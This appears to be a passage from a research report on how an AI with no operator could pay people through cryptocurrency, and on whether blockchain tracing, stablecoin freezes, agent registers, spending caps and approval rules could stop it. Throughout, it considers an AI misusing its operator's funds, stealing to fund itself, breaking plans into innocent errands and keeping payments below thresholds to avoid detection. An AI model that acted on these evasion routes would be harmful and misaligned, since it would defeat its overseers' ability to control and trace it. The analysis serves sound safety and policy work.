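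In the formula for added risk, c (for crypto) and s (for substitutes) therefore depend on the size of the purchase. With the earlier figures of c = 0.6 and s = 0.2, crypto adds 48 percentage points to the chance that an AI without an operator can pay for an errand. For a $1 million project, both might be 0.05, because either route needs a front company. Crypto would then add less than 5 points. If the AI tried to replace the project with small jobs, $1 million would pay for 40,000 errands at $25 each, but all of them would need supervision, and no worker would take on a commitment such as a lease for that fee.

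Cashing out is becoming less of a limit in some ways and more of one in others. FATF says that people increasingly use cryptocurrency for payments as well as investment, and that banks, card networks and large technology companies want to enter the stablecoin market. The more places accept stablecoins, the less often a hired person has to cash out. Meanwhile, the share of surveyed countries with a Travel Rule law rose from 73% to 83% in a year, and the share with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026.

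For small payments, wider acceptance of stablecoins probably matters more than the stricter rules, which mainly affect people who use an exchange. FATF considers it an open question whether stablecoins will become common enough for people to buy goods and services with little need to cash out. If the photographer's landlord and grocer both accepted USDC, the $25 might never reach an exchange.

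## Whether public ledgers make an AI's payments traceable and stoppable

If the photographer spends the 25 USDC directly, no exchange learns of the payment, but anyone can still look it up on the blockchain years later. Marino and Juels accept that this openness can undermine pseudonymity. One objection to the whole worry about cryptocurrency is that an AI paying people this way would leave a permanent public trail. How much the trail helps depends on whether people can see the payment, whether they can attribute it (link the address to the person, organisation or AI that controls it), and whether anybody notices in time and can do something about it.

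On most blockchains, anyone can see a payment. Attributing it takes more work.

### From an address to a name

Analysts usually start by grouping addresses that seem to have the same controller. Suppose an agent creates ten addresses to pay ten photographers and funds them all from an eleventh. The ten payments look unrelated, but the transfers that funded the addresses are public too. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that researchers repeatedly find shared funding to be one of the strongest signs of a common controller. An AI therefore can't keep its jobs separate just by creating more addresses, even though new addresses are free.

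Analysts can group addresses without learning who controls them. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells blockchain data, describes 20 wallets that submitted nine out of ten x402-type payments on the Base blockchain. One wallet had funded all 20 in the same instalments, so Bitquery concluded that they were a single system, but it could not identify who ran it.

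The owner's name has to come from outside the ledger. An exchange may know which customer uses an address, or somebody may have posted the address online alongside a name. Naming one address can then identify the owner of the others grouped with it. But the grouping can be wrong. Ling and colleagues point out that a company managing wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account, which makes strangers look like a single payer. Bitquery also found scammers sending counterfeit tokens to a wallet to make it look as if they had funded it.

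Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes bitcoin as harder to trace than ether. An Ethereum address has a running balance, like a bank account, while bitcoin moves in separate pieces that an analyst has to follow one by one. But when a payment combines several pieces, one person usually holds the keys to all of them, which helps the analyst link them.

Where the trail leads also depends on how the AI got its tokens. If it took them from its operator's exchange account, the trail leads to the operator, who can shut it down. If an AI without an operator stole them, the trail leads to the victim, who can't help find it. Tracing what the AI spends may work better, because an agent that pays $15 a day for servers sends money to its host's address, and the host can switch off the machine.

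### Mixers and privacy coins

A mixer is a service that breaks the visible link between sender and recipient. The law firm Paul Hastings explains that a mixer may pool tokens from many users and pay each of them back at a new address, often in different amounts. An observer can see the deposits and payouts, but not which deposit matches which payout. Small sums are easier to hide than large ones. If a hundred people each put in $25, an observer with no other information has a one in a hundred chance of matching a payout to the right person, whereas a deposit of $100 million would be easier to trace because few others would be that large.

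Privacy coins are cryptocurrencies whose ledgers can hide payments. Allen and colleagues cite Zcash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, a way of proving that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The network can check that a hidden payment follows the rules without showing its details to the public. With a coin like this, people may not even be able to see the payment.

Privacy coins and mixers both have limits for an AI that wants to hire people. A photographer in San Francisco is less likely to want a privacy coin than a dollar stablecoin, and would have to find somewhere to sell the privacy coin. Authorities can close mixing services. Bybit (2026), a large exchange, reports that German and Swiss authorities disrupted one called Cryptomixer. A mixer also doesn't hide the photographer, who still has a public address and may have an exchange account in their own name.

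### Counting payments by agents

Since x402 payments appear on public blockchains, researchers can try to measure how much AI agents spend. Three groups tried in 2026, and all faced the same problem, because nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. The buyer signs an authorisation, and a company called a facilitator submits it and pays the network fee, but other businesses use the same kind of authorisation for other purposes.

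Ling and colleagues found $772 million of such payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They kept only those submitted by 30 known facilitators, which left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. Then they mapped where the money came from and where it went next, including the transfers that funded the buyers and those that collected the sellers' income.

They classed 21.20% of the payments as fictitious, because the buyer and seller were the same wallet or the money only circulated within a closed group. They classed another 63.78% as internal, because the buyer and seller belonged to the same linked group but some money crossed its boundary. Some of these may be a wallet company's ordinary bookkeeping. The remaining 15.02% went to somebody outside any group they could identify. They could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name.

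Operators can afford to pay themselves millions of times because facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. They conclude that the number of payments reflects how easily people can manufacture activity rather than how many have adopted x402.

TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing, counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments across three blockchains since May 2025 (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). It then removed payments from an address to itself, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million that looked like commerce.

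Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The loose test counted a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments and they averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the commerce, about $154,000, and those that passed the loose test accounted for 7.5%, about $1.9 million. He estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

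| | Ling and colleagues | Hodge | Bitquery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to June 2026 | From May 2025 | August 2026 |
| Blockchains | Base | Base, Solana and Polygon | Five, including Base and Polygon |
| Total counted | $44.1 million | $52.7 million | $2.59 billion |
| What remained | $187,861 reached a named service; at most $20.3 million not provably manufactured | $154,000 to $1.9 million possibly from agents | About $57,000 attributed to agents on Base and Polygon |

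Bitquery's total is so large because it includes every signed payment of this type, and 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Its figure for agents is probably too low. The same article values a single loop of one-cent payments on Polygon at $57,000, and it describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each in 52 days, or about $92,000 in total. Even with that correction, agents were spending very little.

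However, AIs could be paying people more than these counts show, because none of them would include $25 that an agent sent directly to a photographer's wallet.

The three analyses are more informative about attribution. Each group had a complete record of the payments, but none could establish whether an AI had made any particular one. Hodge had to guess from behaviour. His test would miss an agent that repeatedly buys the same service at a fixed price, and it would include an ordinary script whose payments vary. TRM has a commercial interest in his conclusion that agent payments need more monitoring. But the tiny amount he found suggests little demand for monitoring, and the academic study also found that most of the activity was not ordinary trade.

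### Noticing a $25 payment

Banks and exchanges typically look for unusually large or frequent payments. Hodge points out that x402 payments fall below almost every limit on value but exceed almost every limit on number, so controls designed for people don't suit them. A direct payment to a photographer is even harder to detect, because a single $25 payment is normal in both size and frequency.

Marino and Juels suggest adapting fraud-detection systems to look for signs of AI agents. Suppose such a system had to find 100 payments by a dangerous AI among the 18.3 million that Bitquery counted in August. If it caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest, it would raise about 1,830 false alarms, so only about one alert in 21 would be correct. These error rates are invented, and a real system could easily do worse, since developers have few confirmed examples to train it on.

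Investigators are more likely to start from the harm and work backwards. They find the hired person, get the address that paid them and look up what else it has paid for. The public ledger is very useful here because anyone can search it in minutes without asking a bank. But by then it is too late to prevent the act that started the investigation. If the AI pays on delivery, no payment appears on the ledger until the job is done.

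### Freezing stablecoins

Unlike bitcoin and ether, stablecoins have an issuer that can freeze them. According to a Bitquery investigation, Tether's contract has two controls that holders cannot override. One stops an address from sending USDT, and the other deletes the balance of a frozen address. Tether operates both with a single key and doesn't have to warn the holder. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* reports that Circle's blocklist stops an address from receiving USDC as well as sending it.

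Tether freezes much more money than Circle. FXStreet (2026) reports that Tether's freezes had reached $4.4 billion by April 2026, and Bitquery counted 11,045 frozen addresses by August. For Circle, AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* gives about $109 million at 372 addresses in early 2026, and CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* gives about $117 million at 601 wallets in April. The two counts may cover different sets of wallets, but by either count Circle has frozen less than 3% as much money as Tether. According to Hodge, 99.6% of the money paid over x402 is in Circle's USDC, so agents mostly use the stablecoin whose issuer freezes less.

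The amounts frozen also suggest that large cases get an issuer's attention. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, says that Tether froze over $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in twelve months. That is an average of about $461,000 per address, roughly a thousand times the $450 that an AI might keep in a wallet, though a few huge cases raise the average. Tether could technically freeze $450 too, but somebody would have to identify the address and ask Tether to freeze it.

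An issuer might not freeze stolen funds even when the sum is large. In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. The investigator ZachXBT found that they moved about 232 million USDC to Ethereum over six hours through the transfer system of Circle, which issues USDC, and that Circle froze none of it, according to ForkLog. Circle defended its limited role by citing legal boundaries (Kirui, 2026).

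Tether has also let money through after an official warning. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that an address belonging to Huione, a Cambodian group, sent at least $1.4 billion in USDT after US authorities had named the group as a money launderer. The payments went through even though people could see them and knew they came from Huione.

Acting faster would lead to more mistakes. Shortly before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed lawsuit in New York. AMLBot says one of them was the contract of a blockchain bridge that many people used. Bitquery found that Tether had frozen many people's tokens by mistake and taken more than a year to release them. A photographer who accepted an AI's payment in good faith could have their tokens frozen in the same way.

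### What happened to Bybit's money

The theft from Bybit is a good test of tracing because the whole industry was watching. On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.46 billion, most of it in ether. Hacken, a security company, says researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes. Five days after the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea, listed 51 addresses and asked companies to block money coming from them (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). By then the thieves had spread the money over thousands of addresses. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* cites an estimate that they laundered at least $160 million in the first 48 hours.

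Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals of the funds investigators could still trace. ForkLog reported his figures for 4 March, 20 March and 21 April. The May figures are calculated from dollar amounts in Poddar's *Bybit hack update* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
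| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |
| Late May | About 50% | About 46% | About 4.5% |

The share of the stolen money that analysts had lost track of fell in March, presumably because they found some of it again. It rose again after the thieves turned to mixers. The frozen share barely changed, even when analysts could trace almost nine-tenths of the money. They could often see where the money was, but it was in bitcoin or ether, which nobody could freeze, or with services that would not cooperate.

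Most of the stolen money then disappeared. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* cites an estimate by the tracing company Elliptic that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion within six months. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), through which several governments monitor sanctions on North Korea, reported that the thieves had cashed out all of it by September 2025. "All" must mean nearly all, because Bybit said in August 2026 that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that another $30.5 million was frozen, which together is about 5% of what was stolen.

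That month Bybit also announced a lawsuit against North Korea and a court order freezing some of the stolen tokens. The order covers the people holding or moving the tokens, whom the court papers call John Does. Eighteen months after the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, nobody had identified them.

Tracing did have some effect. Hacken mentions that investigators froze and seized about $150,000 that had reached an exchange. German authorities also closed eXch, an exchange without identity checks that had handled about $200 million of the stolen funds. Such closures make laundering harder for the next thief but have not ended it. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) describes thieves again moving money faster than parts of the industry could block it.

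An AI without North Korea's network of brokers would probably get much less from a theft that size. But it doesn't need $1.46 billion or a broker to pay for errands, and no team of analysts would be watching a $450 wallet. The case is more relevant to an AI that funds itself by stealing. The FBI asked companies to block the thieves' addresses and tokens derived from them. An exchange might refuse stolen tokens from a photographer who had been paid with them, and the photographer would then have good reason to turn down the next job.

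### Who has most to fear from tracing

An AI might avoid traceable payments if it expected discovery to lead to a shutdown. But tracing mainly threatens the hired person, whom police can find and arrest more easily than the payer, as with North Korea's laptop hosts and with recruited saboteurs.

The threat of tracing should discourage people who know that a job is criminal. This is valuable because an AI might need such people for its most serious plans. The threat is least effective against plans that the AI has divided into innocent-looking errands, because someone who thinks they are only checking a library's opening hours has no reason to worry about a payment record.

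Such plans are also vulnerable because they need many payments. Suppose an AI hires 20 people and the police have a 2% chance of noticing each job. The chance that they notice at least one is then about 33%. If the payments came from linked addresses, the police could find the other 19 recipients' addresses the same day and ask exchanges for names. Discovering one job early could stop a plan that takes months, but it would not stop a plan that needs one courier for one afternoon.

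Bank and card records are private, but they include names, so an investigator with legal authority can get a name without guesswork, although that name may be borrowed or stolen. On a blockchain, the investigator can see the whole pattern of payments at once but may never learn the payer's name.

For an AI that misuses its operator's accounts, paying by card is probably riskier than paying from a crypto address the operator doesn't know about. The bank screens a card payment before it goes through and lists it on the operator's statement, while the operator gets no statement for the unknown address. If an AI without an operator borrows a helper's account, the police can question the helper, but if it pays from its own wallet, they have nobody to question on the payer's side.

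A public ledger makes a careless AI easier to catch only if its plan is long and someone is looking. For a single small payment, a card offers more chances to intervene than a ledger does.

### Registering agents and limiting what they spend

Several proposals try to supply what the ledger lacks, including a register of agents. ERC-8004, a standard that reached Ethereum in January 2026, gives each registered agent a token that points to a description of it, and lets others record its reputation and check its work. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains by September. Hodge notes that owners' claims on such registers are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants in agent payments don't make them. Registration would help a seller choose between honest agents, but an AI with something to hide can stay off the register.

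Another approach is to require proof that an agent is acting for a person. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed permissions called mandates, which set out what an agent may spend for its user. Like the identity checks in x401, this requirement would stop an AI without an operator only where sellers insist on it, and a photographer who wants $25 has little reason to. It would also fail if the AI found a person to vouch for it or stole someone's credentials.

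Spending caps are easier to introduce because the operator can set them alone. Shen and colleagues describe newer Ethereum wallets that can give an agent limited, revocable authority instead of the full private key. With a cap of $100 a month, an agent that went unnoticed for a year could divert at most $1,200. This reduces the risk from an AI that misuses its operator's funds, but the cap covers only the operator's wallet, so it doesn't apply to tokens that the AI has earned or stolen and holds at its own address.

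Unusual payments could also require a human's approval. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a human's signature. They also suggest that platforms able to freeze funds, such as stablecoin issuers, could ask for evidence of human approval, perhaps a fingerprint or face scan on a phone. They warn that an AI might trick people into approving payments without reading them. Speed is also a problem because, as Hodge points out, x402 has no step between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission where anyone could review a payment.

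| Measure | AI misusing its operator's funds | AI without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary register | Helps trace the operator, if the wallet is on it | Not bound |
| Proof of a person | May pass on the operator's proof, within the mandate | Blocked where sellers insist, unless somebody vouches for it |
| Cap set in the wallet | Limits the loss | Not bound |
| Approval set in the wallet | Works if the person reads the request | Not bound |
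| Approval required by the issuer | Works if the person reads the request | Bound while it uses that stablecoin |

Only the last measure would directly restrict an AI without an operator, regardless of whom it paid. The issuer could program its stablecoin to reject transfers that lacked approval, just as it already rejects transfers from blocked addresses. But the issuer can't tell which wallets belong to AIs, so it would have to apply the rule to people's wallets too. If it required approval only above $1,000, to spare most users the trouble, the AI could still pay 40 photographers $25 each. Requiring approval for every payment would stop those payments too, but the stablecoin would no longer be permissionless for anyone, and an AI that could find people willing to accept ether could still pay them.
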